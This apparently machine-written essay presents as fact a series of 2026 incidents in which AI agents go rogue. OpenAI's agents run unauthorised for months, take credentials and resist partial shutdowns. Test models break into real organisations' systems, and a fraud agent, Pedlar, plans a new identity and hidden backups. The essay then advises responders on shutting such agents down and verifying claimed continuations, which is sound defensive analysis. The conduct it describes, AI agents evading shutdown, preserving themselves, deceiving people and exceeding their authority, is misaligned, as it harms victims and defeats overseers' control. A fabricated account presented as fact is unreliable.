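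METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and concludes that these agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

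METR expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents continued their unauthorised activity despite several partial shutdowns, and stopped only once OpenAI gave the problem high priority. This is consistent with METR's judgement. Unlike a company in OpenAI's position, investigators pursuing Pedlar would not own the machines, weights or logs, so METR's reassurance does not apply to an agent on a public model. The companies had also taken part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice.

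The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would create a way to shut down dangerous models. But an order to a company could not delete copies of the weights that other people had already downloaded.

### Who would run the weights again

Running a strong open model costs money. Kimi K3 needs at least eight high-end processors with one common serving program. If each rented for $5 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cost of a 730-hour month would be

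8 × $5 × 730 = $29,200

An agent earning $50 a job would need 584 jobs a month to pay for that, or about 19 a day. At the same price, running a weaker model on one processor would cost $3,650 a month, or 73 jobs. The owner could spend less by running the agent for a few hours a day, or by paying a company that hosts the model and charges for the text it processes.

These costs would discourage casual attempts more than determined ones. Authorities could ask hardware companies to check their customers, but renting a machine with eight processors is ordinary, and a front for an agent would look much like an honest business.

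The people most likely to bear the cost have different reasons. A sympathiser may miss the agent or believe it deserves to exist. No rogue agent is known to have had such followers, but some people who lost Soulmate or GPT-4o companions tried to recreate them, so the motive is realistic. Sympathisers also have the best reason to give an agent its own money and let it run unsupervised, because they may see its independence as the point of restoring it. But they would want Pedlar in particular, and they could make only a fresh agent from the public weights.

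A criminal is more interested in income, and would value Pedlar's passwords and its notes on clients who never checked invoices. Its weights would be worth no more than those of any other capable model, especially since a holder can retrain a model to be dishonest. A criminal also has good reason to keep control, because an independent agent could spend the proceeds on its own servers or attract the police. Emotet's operators, similarly, sold access to infected machines but kept control of the network. The main attraction of an independent agent would be distance from the crime, since an agent that finds its own victims leaves fewer instructions that could be used as evidence in court.

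Researchers would run the weights to find out why the agent did harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents. A researcher would normally keep the agent in a closed environment and has no reason to give it independence, but could give it outside access by mistake. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, a company testing models for Anthropic and OpenAI, mistakenly gave the models internet access, and they then broke into real organisations' systems.

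An accident of that kind could be worse than a sympathiser's deliberate attempt to restore the agent, because researchers may have the agent's logs. If they load those logs to reproduce its behaviour, they have started something close to a continuation of the original agent.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in, read the transcripts, which put some of the old agents' records in its context. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR did not notice the model lying about them, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. METR did find the model gullible, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told the Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Reading an agent's records is evidently different from resuming its work, though the records can still influence the model that reads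 them.

### Checking a claim that an agent is back

Suppose one of Pedlar's former clients receives a message that begins "Pedlar is running again." The name doesn't prove that Pedlar sent it, since anyone can put that name in a new agent's instructions. A new agent might also read a news story about Pedlar, see that they both run on the same model, and conclude that it must be Pedlar. Its claim would be honest in the sense that it matched everything in its context.

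Other claims would be lies. A fraudster could use Pedlar's name to frighten former victims into paying, and another agent could use it to win over Pedlar's former partners. A real continuation of Pedlar, however, would have good reason to use a different name. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, according to Transformer, the agent considered taking a new identity so it could continue after somebody exposed the malicious code.

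Old keys offer a stronger test than names. An investigator can ask the claimant to sign a new random message with the key to Pedlar's wallet, then check the signature against the matching public key. The message has to be new, or the claimant could send a signature that Pedlar made before the raid. A valid signature shows that the claimant can use the key, but a thief who had copied the key could also produce one. An invalid or missing signature shows little, because a continuation might have recovered the notes but not the key.

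Questions about private knowledge come closer to testing the agent's memory. Investigators could ask about a fact that Pedlar had recorded and never told anyone, such as which clients it had marked as careless. They need a record of the facts to check the answers, so they should copy the notes before erasing them. That copy could leak, so they have to guard it closely. A hash is safer to keep because nobody could reconstruct a long document from the hash alone. If the claimant produces a file with the same hash as Pedlar's old client list, it has that exact file.

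Several questions together can be persuasive even if each is imperfect. Suppose investigators think that there is a 1 per cent chance that a claimant has Pedlar's notes, which is odds of 1 to 99. A claimant with the notes would answer a given question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and one without them would guess correctly 5 per cent of the time. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. After n correct answers the odds are

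18ⁿ to 99

If the questions are independent, two correct answers raise the chance to about 77 per cent, and three raise it to about 98 per cent. But if the claimant has broken into one client's mailbox and all three questions concern that client, three correct answers are little stronger evidence than one.

| Who claims to be Pedlar | Can sign with the old key | Knows what only the notes recorded | Knows what clients were told |
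|---|---|---|---|
| A continuation from a recent hidden backup | If the backup includes the key | Yes | Yes |
| A continuation from the March backup | If the backup includes the key | Up to March | Up to March |
| A thief with only the key | Yes | No | No |
| A former client | No | No | Only that client's dealings |
| A fresh agent with Pedlar's name | No | No | Only what it can find or learn from others |

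No test in the table can distinguish a continuation from a person who has stolen all of Pedlar's files and types the answers. The difference may not matter much to the victims, because either could use the client list. It would matter to a court and to anyone deciding whether to arrest a person or shut down a server.

### What responders should do first

If an agent's state matters more than its public weights, responders should spend more of their time on the state. The benefit of an action is roughly the harm it would prevent multiplied by its chance of working. Trying to recall public weights has almost no chance of working, so it should come last, however dangerous the model is. Responders can reach most of the agent's other parts, at least for a while.

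1. Stop every process and cut off every account at the same time. Police did this with Emotet's servers, because an operator who sees half of a network disappear will use the other half to recover. Investigators should copy the disks before they erase anything.
2. Cancel credentials and move the money. Anyone who has copied a password can use it immediately, with or without the agent. If investigators find a wallet key, they should use it, with legal authority, to transfer the coins to a wallet they control. Destroying their copy of the key would not stop someone who had another.
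3. Look for other copies of the durable state, including backups, mailboxes and anything the agent posted in public.
4. Compare the weights with the published files. If the agent trained its own version, that version may be rare enough to be worth hunting for.
5. Warn the people named in the notes. A list of clients who never check invoices loses most of its value once those clients start checking.
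6. Test the public model for the behaviour that caused the harm, using the logs, and report the results to the publisher and to people who run it.

The order would change for a closed model. When OpenAI locked its research model's weights in July, it could prevent anyone from running them, and a defender in that position should lock the weights at the start. The order would also change if investigators found that the harm came mainly from a tendency in the weights. Wiping Pedlar's notes would still protect Pedlar's victims, but the publisher's other users would need the test results quickly.

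### The possibility of hidden backups

The obvious objection is that investigators can never be sure they have found all of an agent's state. A few pages of instructions and a client list could be almost anywhere, and an agent that expected a raid might have made several copies. If investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k copies escapes them is

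1 − 0.9ᵏ

The probability is 10 per cent for one copy and 41 per cent for five. The second figure assumes that the finds are independent, which they would not be in practice, since one log might list all five locations or none.

Recent incidents partly support the objection. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents went undetected for about two months and obtained secret keys and credentials in that time. According to Transformer, detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days in each of the summer's incidents, and weeks or months in some. An agent with that much time could copy a small file many times.

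However, an agent's logs may reveal a hidden backup. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents deceived people or exceeded their instructions, but no agent in those cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence in its logs. METR also found that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. An agent that planned a hidden backup would therefore probably have discussed it in its own text, where someone who read the full logs could find it. This helps only if the logs survive, and Pedlar kept its logs on its own servers, with no company monitoring them. METR's list also omits any agent that hid its actions well enough to escape notice.

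Hidden backups do not make public weights a better target. For a continuation to start, three things have to be true, and the chance of all three can be written as

P(continuation) = P(a usable model exists) × P(state survives) × P(someone or something starts it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With a public model the first term is already close to 1, and defenders can't reduce it. Even with a closed model it might not fall to zero, because someone could use the notes with a different model. Defenders therefore have to work on the other two terms, by searching for state and by watching for attempts to use it.

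Investigators can also make a surviving backup less useful. If they close Pedlar's accounts, move its coins and warn its clients, someone who finds the March backup will recover a record of a business that no longer exists. The backup would still contain Pedlar's notes on how to deceive people, and a new agent could try those methods on new clients. Investigators can prepare for that by giving banks and payment companies a description of the fraud, which would also help against agents with no connection to Pedlar.
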